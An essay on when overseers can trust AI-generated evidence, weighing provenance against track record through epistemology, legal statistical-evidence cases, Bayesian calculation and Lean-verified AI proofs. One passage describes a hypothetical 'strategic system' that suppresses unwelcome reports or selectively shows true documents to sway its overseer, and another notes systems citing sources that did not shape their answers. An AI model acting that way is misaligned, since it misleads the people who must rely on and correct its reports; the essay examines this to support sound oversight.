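# Trusting AI-Generated Evidence by Its Sources or by the System's Track Record

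## Two reasons to believe what an AI system reports

AI-generated evidence is any output of an AI system that someone offers in support of a conclusion, such as an analysis of accident data, a test result, a summary of a long file or a forecast. The overseer is the person or body that must decide whether to act on it, such as a manager, an auditor, a judge or a regulator. Overseers usually cannot redo the work, since people use the system to avoid doing it themselves. They can instead ask what the claim rests on (its provenance) or how often the system has been right about similar claims before (its track record).

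The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has recently had to make decisions of this sort. Pawlyk (2026), writing in Politico, describes how the agency uses a tool from the software company Palantir to search safety data for signs of trouble with takeoffs and landings. According to The Independent's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls* (2026), the tool's findings reportedly led the agency to ban side-by-side landings at San Francisco's airport. Bloomberg's *FAA Warns of San Francisco Airport Delays, Adds Safety Rule* (2026) reports a drop in arrivals from 54 planes an hour to 36, though a runway repaving project accounts for some of that. The Independent's article calls the safety issues "unspecified" and doesn't say what the tool found or how many of its earlier warnings were sound. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, watched a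 live demonstration and found it "pretty impressive", but watching a demonstration is not the same as checking the tool's sources or counting its correct warnings.

The concern here is findings openly made by AI, which can be authentic and still wrong. Forged recordings are a separate problem for courts. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*, distinguish evidence that everyone agrees came from an AI system from evidence that one side suspects is a deepfake. In their view, when nobody disputes the AI origin, a court has to ask how the system produced its output and whether that output is reliable enough to help. With a disputed recording, the question is whether it records a real event. *AI-generated evidence*, a guide for judges from the US National Center for State Courts (NCSC), makes the same distinction.

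### Provenance and track record

A witness tells a jury that a landlord knew about a broken boiler, and she hands over the landlord's signed reply to the tenant's complaint. The jurors need to know very little about her. She may have a poor memory and a grudge, but they can read the letter themselves. By contrast, a patient prescribed an unfamiliar pill cannot follow the pharmacology and has seen none of the doctor's grounds for choosing it. The patient still has quite a good reason to take it, because this doctor has treated the family for twenty years and people have generally got better.

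The letter is part of the provenance of the witness's claim. Provenance is what a claim rests on and how it came about: the documents, data and steps behind it. The *Provenance XG Final Report* (2010) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, similarly defines a resource's provenance as a record of the "entities and processes involved in producing and delivering or otherwise influencing" it. A file's creation date is part of its provenance, but its size is not, because size has no bearing on how the file came to exist. The report distinguishes provenance from trust, which it treats as a judgment that people base partly on provenance and that depends on the intended use. A complete account of a claim's provenance may therefore give people a strong reason to disbelieve it.

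That happens when the speaker turns out to have been in no position to know. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines someone resting in a parked car with eyes closed while a voice nearby describes the make and color of each passing vehicle. It seems reasonable to believe the voice. Then the listener looks up, sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, and no longer has that reason to believe the descriptions, even though they haven't changed.

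The doctor's twenty years are a track record, or record for short, meaning how often past claims of a given kind proved right when someone checked them. Goldman explains why such a history can persuade a person who understands none of the medicine. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of drugs, so repeatedly naming one that works is unlikely to be luck. The kind of claim matters because success with rashes is weak support for an opinion about a heart murmur. *evaluating expertise a clear box model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls judging an expert purely by past accuracy a black-box view because it ignores how the expert reaches decisions. According to the post, accuracy is what one ultimately wants to know about, but records are sometimes incomplete or do not exist yet. This is often a problem for AI systems, since a company that replaces its model with a newer one has, strictly,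 a system with no record.

### The failed alarm

Suppose a company regularly tests the alarms in its plant and logs each test. The logs pile up faster than anyone can read them, so the company has an AI system read them. The system reports that one log shows an alarm did not sound when the test called for it. The safety manager, who is the overseer, can stop work in that part of the plant, send an engineer to repeat the test, or let work continue.

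To check the provenance, the manager would want to know which log and line the system is citing, whether the file came straight from the test equipment or was typed in by hand, and whether it is this week's. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging AI advice in industrial plants, similarly distinguishes between trusted plant channels, retrieved documents, out-of-date values and unsupported assertions by the model. Under its rule, evidence is trusted because of its source, never because the model describes it as trustworthy. The system's statement that its finding is "well supported by the logs" would therefore give the manager no further reason to believe it.

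To examine the system's track record, she would look up the earlier times it reported a failed alarm and an engineer checked, and count how many of those alarms had really failed. She could then calculate how much the new report should change her belief, though she would also need to account for how rare failed alarms are.

She might first wonder whether the report is evidence or only a tip. In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, the philosophers Khosrowi and Finn discuss that question for AI reconstructions of broken artifacts. A hypothesis gives people a reason to look for evidence, while evidence can itself support further conclusions. They do not think the boundary is sharp, because it depends on how much support the claim already has. Drawing on Wendy Parker's work on computer simulation, they argue that the output of a properly tested system can at least be evidence that other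 evidence exists. The alarm report fits that description closely, because it points to a log that is the evidence bearing on the alarm.

Three different claims are easy to confuse here. "The log contains a line recording a failure" is a claim about a file, and opening the file mostly settles it. "The alarm failed" is a claim about a device, and the log might be wrong if the test equipment was faulty. "The alarm would fail in a fire" is a prediction, and good sources for the claim about the file give it weaker support.

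### Four positions an overseer can be in

In the easiest case, the system has both good sources and a good record. It names the log, the line it cites is there, and its earlier reports have mostly been right. People may then be tempted to act without opening the file, and after some months to stop opening files altogether. *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for policy and development research, gives some idea of how people behave with a system they have come to trust. AVA links its claims to particular pages of a curated collection. Users reported that they checked those pages selectively, typically when a claim was surprising, counterintuitive or numerical, and that they had found no mismatches. Selective checking is a sensible use of limited time, but users could have missed a wrong claim that sounded ordinary, so the absence of reported mismatches is less reassuring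 than it appears.

When the sources are good but the track record is poor, the manager is inclined to accept the report because the line is on her screen, but also to dismiss it because the last several reports were false alarms. If the only question is what the log contains, she can read it herself, and the system's past errors hardly matter. If the line needs interpreting, because the same code can also mean that a technician had switched the alarm off for maintenance, then the system's history of misreading such codes matters a great deal.

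Now suppose the sources are poor but the record is good. The system reports a failed alarm and cannot cite a log, or cites one that nobody can find, but nearly all its earlier reports have been right. Many people would act on the report, as they would if it came from a colleague with good instincts. A manager who has to justify every stoppage in writing may drop it because there is no log to put in the file. Both reactions are understandable, and without more details it is not obvious which is the worse mistake.

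It is often right to ignore a report that has neither good sources nor a good track record behind it, but the report may still be worth checking as a hypothesis. If an engineer can repeat the test in ten minutes and a dead alarm could lead to deaths, the manager can send the engineer without believing the system at all. She should also distinguish a system that has often been wrong, which she has reason to doubt, from one that nobody has ever checked, whose reliability is unknown.

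### Why good sources and a good record come apart

A system can be reliable without being able to show the grounds for its answers. Khosrowi and Finn illustrate this with an imaginary system called AlphaPot. Its developers train it on a great many 3D scans of pottery, deliberately damaging parts of each model and making the system predict the missing shape. They then test it on broken pots that it has never seen but whose original shape they know, and it reconstructs them accurately. When an archaeologist gives it a pot whose missing pieces nobody has recovered, it produces a detailed, plausible model. The archaeologist can rely on AlphaPot's good record but has no document to read or argument to follow, because what the system has learned is spread over thousands of pots in patterns that may be too subtle for people to perceive. The archaeologist also can't check the model against equations,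 because nobody has written down the rules of ancient pottery in that form.

AlphaPot does not exist, but a simpler related system, IberianVoxel, completes broken Iberian ceramics. Archaeologists rated its results between "Good" and "Very Good" and judged them correct in style, though this does not establish that the pots really looked that way. The thought experiment still shows that a system can deserve belief because of its track record, even if it offers little that a human could inspect.

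The second half of the expectation fails because a system can easily attach real documents that didn't shape its answer. It can retrieve a dozen files, write an answer influenced by two of them and list five others underneath. *ProvenAI* (2026) distinguishes the documents a system nominally used from those that actually affected its output, and argues that an audit trail has to show both. The plant's system might flag a log because of odd formatting at the top of the file, then provide a working link to the genuine log as if its alarm readings had prompted the report. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to trace what AI agents do, adds that even a faithful account of what influenced an answer doesn't establish what justifies it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

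Wang and colleagues point out that a correct final answer does not show which evidence supported it. A system can misread the log and still be right about the alarm. So the manager cannot infer from a good track record that today's report has good sources, and she cannot infer a good track record from a working link.

### Ground truth, checking, confidence and motive

A track record is only as reliable as the answers used to check it. Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the system being judged. AlphaPot's developers had ground truth for their test pots, but the archaeologist doesn't have it for the incomplete pot. An engineer can get it for the failed alarm by triggering the device and listening. Asking a second AI system that learned from the same material is a poor substitute for ground truth. Goldman similarly argues that agreement from a guru's slavish followers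 adds no evidence, because they would have agreed with whatever the guru said.

A checkable claim is one whose truth the overseer can establish with acceptable effort, before acting on it or soon afterwards. Whether a claim is checkable depends partly on when one asks. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130. In 2000 only specialists could say whether it would happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to tell. Laypeople can learn from repeated successes of this kind that astronomers know something, but those successes are little use to an overseer who must act this week. Some claims never become checkable in the relevant way. If the ban on side-by-side landings at San Francisco prevents a collision, nobody will be able to observe that it did, although the delays are visible to everyone.

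Many systems attach a degree of confidence to what they report. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the system is right. In a well-calibrated system, claims made at 80% confidence turn out true 80% of the time. (Goldman, following Philip Kitcher, instead uses "calibration" for a scientist's practice of judging colleagues by his own opinions.) A well-calibrated system may still be wrong often. It may also be unhelpful, since a system that gives every alarm the average failure rate may be well calibrated but is no help in deciding which alarm to test.

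Finally, the manager may face a strategic system, meaning one that chooses what to report partly for the effect the report will have on the overseer. A system could do this without malice. If it has learned that reports of trouble annoy its users, it might make fewer of them. Goldman observes that when two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person's credibility suffers badly, and that interests can also bias sincere opinions. He cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A strategic system could choose which true documents to show, or be accurate on every occasion except the one that matters to it, so an overseer cannot assume that either basis for belief is safe from manipulation.

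Goldman thinks that a track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get when choosing between experts, while *ADMITBench* emphasizes the source. They disagree less than it seems, because Goldman's layperson mostly cannot assess the expert's grounds, whereas an engineer in a plant can read a gauge. Which basis oversight should rely on depends largely on what the system has claimed. The safety manager can check a claim about an alarm's past behavior by opening a log. If the system instead forecasts that the same alarm will fail next winter, she can inspect the data behind the forecast, but the data cannot settle whether the alarm will fail, so she probably has to rely more on the system's record on earlier forecasts.

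## Whether a good record is enough to justify belief

If the safety manager relies on the system's record of correct forecasts to conclude that an alarm will fail next winter, she believes this without knowing why it should be true. Philosophers disagree about whether such a belief is justified, which roughly means formed in a proper way and not by guessing. A justified belief may still be false.

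Goldman's work supports relying on the record. In 1979 he proposed process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A reliable process tends to produce true beliefs. It can make some mistakes, but one success isn't enough to make it reliable. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) borrows his example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a bad machine's lucky cup gives no reason to expect another.

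Process reliabilism does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Suppose the plant's AI system reads logs correctly 95% of the time, but nobody has ever measured its accuracy. A manager who simply accepts its reports is still justified on this theory. Evidentialism, whose best-known defenders are Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, holds that a belief is justified only if it fits the evidence the believer has. This manager has only a report from a system she knows nothing about, so an evidentialist would tell her to withhold judgment. Now suppose the system is right only half the time, but a dishonest supplier has shown her convincing figures showing 95% accuracy. Evidentialism counts her belief as justified because it fits her evidence, while process reliabilism does not because an unreliable process produced it.

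An evidentialist can use a record that the manager has examined because it is evidence, and a reliabilist can use it because reading a log is normally a reliable process. They disagree about reliability that nobody has noticed, not about whether to trust records or sources. Unnoticed reliability is of little use to the manager, because she can't cite it to defend a decision or tell a reliable system from a similar-looking one that is usually wrong, so she needs to have seen the record whichever theory is correct.

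### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five things that a layperson can use to choose between two experts who disagree:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each
- what third parties think of their expertise, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past track records

The expert's arguments concern the grounds for the claim, and only the last item on the list is the track record itself. Credentials are second-hand evidence, since they show that someone else once examined what the expert knew. The expert's interests are neither grounds nor track record, but they affect how far one can trust the other evidence the expert offers.

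Laypeople often cannot judge the arguments directly because the premises are technical, but Goldman thinks they can sometimes judge them indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more, even if the listener can't tell whether any single answer is correct. He is warier of relying on quick, smooth replies, because a skilled debater can produce them without knowing more. Such replies are an especially bad guide to whether a language model is right, because it can write fluently either way.

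Goldman shows that a second opinion helps only if the second party is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose a second AI system reviews the first one's reports and endorses 80% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. Its endorsement adds nothing, even though it rejects some reports.

Even the track record, which Goldman considers potentially the best of the five, is often unavailable. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to research an expert witness's past. Goldman suggests that a few experts with verified records can vouch for others, including people they have trained. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later response to this literature, argues that a novice can either assess the issue directly or assess the people who testify about it, and that the first option is extremely unpromising because the experts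 know so much more.

### Computational reliabilism

A computer simulation may take more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls epistemic opacity. If justification required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe the results of such a simulation. Durán and Formanek therefore adapt Goldman's theory into what they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time.

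Durán and Formanek differ from Goldman in one important way. Under Goldman's theory, believers don't have to justify the process, but Durán and Formanek want researchers who call a method reliable to give reasons. This brings them quite close to evidentialism. Those reasons depend on other methods that need reasons of their own, and they admit they cannot say where this chain ends. In a plant it presumably ends with something nobody seriously doubts, such as an engineer pressing the test button and hearing nothing.

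The reasons Durán and Formanek have in mind go well beyond a count of past successes. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world. Researchers can also draw on the history of techniques that worked or failed, and on expert knowledge, though Durán and Formanek consider the latter rather weak on its own. Robustness analysis looks for results that hold when researchers change the model. In one of their examples, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy peaked at nearly the same time. The share of the population that fell ill was larger in one simulation, by 5% to 10%, which the researchers traced to its cruder assumptions about who meets whom. The agreement is some reason to trust the timing, though two models with the same mistaken assumption would also agree.

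Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts these "reliability indicators" into three types. Technical performance includes accuracy and how developers handled data and errors. Scientific practice concerns whether the concepts built into the algorithm fit what the field already knows. The social construction of reliability is the process of testing, replication and debate through which a community accepts or rejects results. Durán writes that reliability is a propensity and "not merely a matter of track record". It is what the algorithm would usually do across an appropriate range of cases, including new ones, and a hit rate covers only a sample of those cases.

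One of his examples shows why the difference matters. Caruana and colleagues studied a system for predicting pneumonia patients' risk and found that it rated patients with asthma as low risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but physicians assumed that the score compared patients under the same care, when it reflected differences in care. A hospital that sent asthma patients home because of their low scores could be removing the treatment that had made the scores correct, and counting the system's past successes would not have revealed this.

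Durán also argues against requiring transparency, by which he means tracing an output to the variables and functions that produced it. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It achieved an AUC of 0.954. Durán reads this as about 95% of faces classified correctly, but AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%. The network had therefore apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, though not necessarily one related to crime.

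According to Durán, looking inside the network would not help, because the functions that produced the output cannot also justify it without circularity. The grounds for rejecting the system lie outside it, since criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects it with the distance between someone's eyes. His conclusion about the network seems right, but the example weakens the case for transparency less than he suggests. If an inspection showed that the network relied on the curve of the mouth, that would be an excellent reason to distrust it. Durán concedes in a note that defenders of explainable AI could argue this way. His case is stronger against *requiring* transparency than against using it when it is available.

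His theory also gives an overseer no guidance on how much each indicator should count or what to do when they conflict. For example, a system with excellent accuracy but no scientific rationale might be a breakthrough, or it might be like the face classifier.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose a further indicator for cases where a person and an AI system reach a prediction together. Complementarity means that the team makes smaller errors than either member alone. If L is the average error on a set of cases with known answers, the condition is

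L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}.

They treat a history of complementarity, in which the team outperforms both the human and the AI alone, as evidence that the joint process is reliable, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. No team can beat a perfect AI system, yet deferring to that system would be reliable. And if the human is wrong in 45% of cases, the AI in 40% and the team in 38%, the team achieves complementarity but is still wrong far too often. Complementarity is also hard to achieve. They cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of over 100 studies, in which teams often beat humans alone but on average did not beat the better of the two. An overseer should therefore not assume that a human reviewer has improved on the AI's reports.

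### Which process produced the report?

All these versions of reliabilism face the generality problem. A success rate belongs to a type of process, and any single output comes from a process of many types. Suppose that 95% of everything the plant's system reports is correct. Its reports of failed alarms are correct 80% of the time, but only 40% of the time when the alarm is the oldest model. It has made two such reports about that model in the east wing, and both were correct. Today it reports that an alarm of that model in the east wing has failed. The process that produced this report has a success rate of 95%, 80%, 40% or 100%, depending on how we describe the process. According to process reliabilism, the manager's belief is justified if the process was reliable, but the definition does not specify which of these figures to use.

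Asking whether an AI system is reliable may also require specifying where it is used. Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as perhaps only "locally" reliable. It had some success in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM exaggerated this. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best judgment.

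Ferrario and colleagues narrow the choice of reference class by holding fixed the prediction task, the AI system, and the protocol by which people consult it, while letting the cases and the people vary. That rules out some bad comparisons, such as using a record from before the company changed its review procedure. But someone still has to decide whether "reading alarm logs" is one task or several. Evidentialists face this problem too, because a manager who treats the record as evidence has to choose among the same four figures. She can at least consider all four, whereas a theory that makes justification depend on *the* reliability of the process seems to require a single figure. Choosing a reference class in practice is mostly a matter of measurement.

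### Buses, gatecrashers and lottery tickets

Even an agreed success rate may not justify a belief about one particular case. In 1941 a bus forced a Massachusetts driver into a parked car and did not stop. Only one company ran a line on that street, so the bus probably belonged to that company. The driver sued the company and lost. Martin Smith points out in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that the driver's claim was more likely true than false, which is all that civil courts are supposed to require.

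Philosophers have since refined the example. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two kinds of evidence that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. One is the testimony of an eyewitness who is 70% reliable, and the other is the company's 70% share of the buses in the area. The probability is the same, but courts will generally accept the testimony and not the market share. In another standard case, a thousand people attend a stadium event but only ten bought tickets, so the chance that John, who attended, is a gatecrasher is 99%. Almost nobody thinks a court should convict him on that basis, though a video of him climbing the fence would be enough, even if such videos also mislead 1% of the time.

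Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that such cases lack individualized evidence, which has a suitable causal connection with the particular event. The fence video has that connection, but the ticket count does not. Enoch and colleagues see similarities with their own view but reject the causal theory of knowledge behind hers. They propose sensitivity instead. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but the market share would have been the same. The same reasoning applies to lotteries. Someone whose ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning does not know that it has lost until the results are out, but someone who reads the winning numbers in the newspaper does know, even if the overall chance of error is also one in a million.

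Smith explains the difference by what Enoch and colleagues, summarizing his work, call normic support. If the witness is wrong, there must be some explanation, such as bad light or a lie, but nothing needs explaining if the bus is one of the other 30%. Smith accepts that a belief based on testimony can therefore be better justified than one based on statistics, even when the statistical belief is more probable. Enoch and colleagues reply that it is rather mysterious what makes a mistake call for explanation. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend their account against Michael Pardo, who thinks the law should look for safety, which roughly means that a belief could not easily have been wrong.

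### Is a track record only a statistic?

A track record seems to be the same kind of evidence as the market share. The system was right in 90% of its earlier reports, and that would be true whether or not this alarm had failed. Enoch and colleagues describe evidence of a person's character as "a kind of intrapersonal statistical evidence", which also describes a track record well.

But the manager has the report as well as the record, and whether the system reports a failure may depend on whether the alarm has failed. Suppose two plants have a hundred alarms each. In the first, a flood has ruined 90 of them, and the AI system flags all hundred. In the second, 10 alarms have failed, and the system flags 10, of which 9 have failed. Both systems are right in 90% of their reports. In the first plant, however, every working alarm is flagged too, so a report is no better evidence that an alarm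 has failed than knowing about the flood. In the second, the system flagged only 1 of the 90 working alarms. If the alarm in question had been working, the system would most probably not have flagged it, so the manager's belief that it has failed is sensitive.

A hit rate therefore cannot show whether a report is more like the witness or the market share. The manager also needs to know what the system does with alarms that work. If it does distinguish working alarms from faulty ones, its record measures how far to trust the evidence she has about this alarm, rather than substituting for such evidence. Smith mentions a similar case in which a court held the car rental company Hertz liable for damage done by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. He warns against assuming that evidence is purely statistical just because it includes a proportion. The logo was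 on the truck that did the damage, and the 90% indicated how strongly the logo supported the conclusion that Hertz owned it.

Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that there is a distinction here, since all evidence is statistical. Out of a hundred buses that the eyewitness identifies as Blue Bus buses, about thirty will belong to someone else, and the manager trusts the log because logs of that kind are usually accurate. This reply is right about the risk of error, and Enoch and colleagues largely accept it for the law. They ask whether a parent would choose for their children a legal system that convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, or one that is less philosophically respectable but convicts fewer innocent people. They say that choosing the first would be "epistemological fetishism".

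They still see a practical reason to distrust bare statistics, which they adapt from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. If a court will convict John because nearly everyone at the stadium is a gatecrasher, he gains nothing by buying a ticket. Similarly, if managers at the plant blame a technician for every failed alarm of an old model because most such failures follow careless maintenance, he has little reason to be careful with the next one. An accusation therefore needs evidence that would have been different if the technician had done his job. A well-measured record can be enough when the only decision is whether to send an engineer, because that decision doesn't weaken anyone's incentives in this way.

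### When an AI output is evidence and when it is a hypothesis

Everything so far assumes that the AI's output can count as evidence, which skeptics about computer simulation deny. They say a simulation only works out the consequences of assumptions that people put into it, so its results are predictions that need evidence and cannot provide it. Khosrowi and Finn, who already accept AI outputs as evidence that other evidence exists, argue that generative AI may go further than simulation. Climate models follow equations that scientists already had, whereas AlphaPot, the imaginary pottery system, has to extract patterns from its training data. Its reconstruction might offer new knowledge to an archaeologist who could not extract those patterns, and Khosrowi and Finn call this synthetic evidence.

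Khosrowi and Finn's argument depends partly on the disputed view that patterns come into existence when someone or something represents the data in a certain way. If the patterns were in the scans all along, AlphaPot has only revealed evidence that already existed. For an overseer, this matters less than what turns a hypothesis into evidence, which Khosrowi and Finn say is the support it already has. AlphaPot's reconstruction gets that support from the system's earlier tests, and can then help to show where a pot came from or who traded with whom. Without those tests, the same plausible 3D model would be only a suggestion. Even with them, Khosrowi and Finn do not think synthetic evidence would end an inquiry, because historians would have to interpret it like any other evidence.

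The archaeologist also risks counting the same evidence twice. If AlphaPot learned from a similar intact pot, the archaeologist cannot cite that pot and the reconstruction as two independent reasons for the same conclusion.

### What to ask for

When the manager receives a report of a failed alarm, a process reliabilist would have her ask how often the system is right, and for which kinds of report. An evidentialist would want her to have seen the count of correct reports herself, or at least to have good reason to trust whoever made it. Durán would also have her ask whether the system's method makes sense to people who understand alarms, and whether outsiders have tried to prove it wrong. If an engineer reviews the reports, Ferrario and colleagues would have her compare the combined results of the engineer and the system with what each achieves alone.

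The literature on statistical evidence also gives the manager reason to ask how many working alarms the system has flagged. Suppliers may be less willing to provide this number than the hit rate, but without it she can't tell whether the report has anything to do with this alarm. Smith would probably also want to know what must have gone wrong if the report is false. If the only answer is that some reports are bound to be false, the manager has grounds for sending an engineer but not for disciplining the technician.

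## Calculating how far one AI claim should change a belief

If the supplier tells the safety manager how often its system flags faulty equipment and how often it flags sound equipment, she can calculate how much a new report should change her belief. Suppose engineers checked 1,000 old test logs by hand and found a fault in 100 of them. The AI system flags 90 of the 100 faulty logs and 45 of the 900 sound ones. Today it flags a new log from the same plant.

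When the system flags a log, the chance of a fault is 67%, because only 90 of the 135 old logs it flagged held a fault. The system finds 90% of faults, but that figure doesn't account for false alarms, which made up a third of its flags.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that makes it easy to add more evidence. It works with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Before the flag, the odds of a fault are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The rule is

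odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The system flags 90% of faulty logs and 5% of sound ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 18 gives odds of 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. The lack of a flag has a ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, which lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to just over 1%.

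The starting figure of 10% is the base rate, meaning how common faults are before anyone consults the system. The same flag would raise the probability of a fault to 15% in a newer plant where 1 log in 100 holds a fault, and to 95% in a neglected plant where half the logs do. A supplier's claim that 95% of the system's flags are correct may therefore reflect how common faults are in the customers' equipment as much as how accurate the software is.

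In the flooded plant described earlier, the system flagged every alarm, so a flag has a ratio of 1 and should not change the belief. The other plant's system was also right in 90% of its reports, but its flags have a ratio of 81.

### Adding the source

Now suppose the system cites a file name and line number for 95% of its true flags and 80% of its false ones. A citation that nobody has opened then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. It raises the odds of a fault from 2 to about 2.4, and the probability from 67% to 70%.

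Suppose instead that the company makes the system cite a source for every flag, so having a citation no longer distinguishes one flag from another. A reviewer opens each source and finds support for 98% of true flags and 10% of false ones. (A false flag can seem supported if, for example, the cited line exists but the code on it means something else.) Finding support multiplies the odds by 9.8, from 2 to 19.6, which raises the probability from 67% to 95%.

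| What the manager learns about a flagged log | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1 | 67% |
| It has a citation, which nobody has opened | 1.2 | 70% |
| It has no citation, though the system could have given one | 0.25 | 33% |
| A reviewer opened the source and found support | 9.8 | 95% |
| A reviewer opened the source and found no support | 0.02 | 4% |

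The manager can learn much more from a missing citation than from one she hasn't opened, because the system omits citations from false flags four times as often as from true ones. If she has no time to open any sources, she should at least be wary of flags that come without one.

These calculations can multiply one likelihood ratio by another because the reviewer's 98% and 10% describe logs that the system has already flagged. If the manager knew only how the reviewer performs on ordinary logs, she would have to assume that the system's flag and the reviewer's finding are conditionally independent. This means that among faulty logs, and separately among sound ones, a flag from the system makes the reviewer no more or less likely to find support.

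That assumption often fails because the reviewer and the system make mistakes on the same logs. Suppose the reviewer wrongly finds support in 10% of ordinary sound logs, but in 60% of the sound logs that the system flagged, because both mistake a maintenance code for a failure. The true ratio is then 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6, and the probability of a fault is 77%. A manager who used the 10% figure would still think it was 95%.

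### When the record stops mattering

If the manager opens the file and reads the line herself, she no longer needs to know how good the system is at finding such lines. The system's record was useful because it indicated whether the line was likely to be there. Once she has seen it, the record has nothing to add on that point. In symbols,

P(claim | verified grounds, record) = P(claim | verified grounds).

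Once the grounds for a claim have been verified, the system's track record gives no further reason to change the belief. In probability theory, this is called *screening off*. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to arguments and authority in a 2007 essay, which the forum LessWrong later reopened for discussion in *Seq Rerun Argument Screens Off Authority*.

Verification fully screens off the system's track record only when the verification is complete. Suppose a cruder system's flags had a likelihood ratio of 3, so that a flagged log had a 25% chance of holding a fault. If the reviewer described above finds support for a flag, the probability of a fault is 95% with the plant's system and 77% with the cruder one, so the manager still has good reason to care which system she bought. With a reviewer who finds support for only 0.1% of false flags, the probabilities rise to 99.9% and 99.7%, and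 the track record hardly matters.

The manager can also verify everything the system cited and still miss something it left out. A second log might show that a technician had disconnected the alarm before the test. A system with a good record is more likely to have looked for that log and mentioned it, so its record keeps some value even after she has read the source.

### Proofs checked by computer

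Mathematics comes closest to complete verification. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026, with results produced by an internal AI model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that formal proofs break an argument into steps so basic that a machine can verify each one, with the aim of removing "expertise and persuasion from the picture". How often OpenAI's models make mistakes is therefore relevant only to results that have not passed this check. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers, none with a Lean version, because of a sign error.

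The reader still has to trust, or check, that the formal statement is the intended one. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, note that a Lean certificate shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

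That slip would do little harm, because no proof of a false statement will pass, but a statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. Zhang (2026), in *Sage*, lists the ways in which a translation can compile and still be wrong, including altered bounds and vacuous truths, which hold only because nothing meets their conditions. Zhang's translation system, which checks meaning as well as code, produced at least one faithful version in four attempts for 73.3% of problems in a competition set. An earlier system did so for 42.0%. Those rates are specific to particular systems and problems, but they show that code which compiles is weak evidence of a faithful statement.

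About 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, and Xena found that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had supplied some code with each paper without claiming that it covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" and looked no further would have been too confident that the main theorem was correct.

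Some formal statements are much harder to check than others. One of OpenAI's results concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, which human experts have checked, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, but its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. According to Xena, the best evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is a likelihood argument. If one of the groups were defined wrongly, the theorem would probably be false, and a proof would be very unlikely to exist. The argument doesn't help rule out a vacuous statement, because that would be easy to prove.

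Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to look at the 13 million lines of code. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the work until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a bad proof, so relying on the check still requires some trust in Lean.

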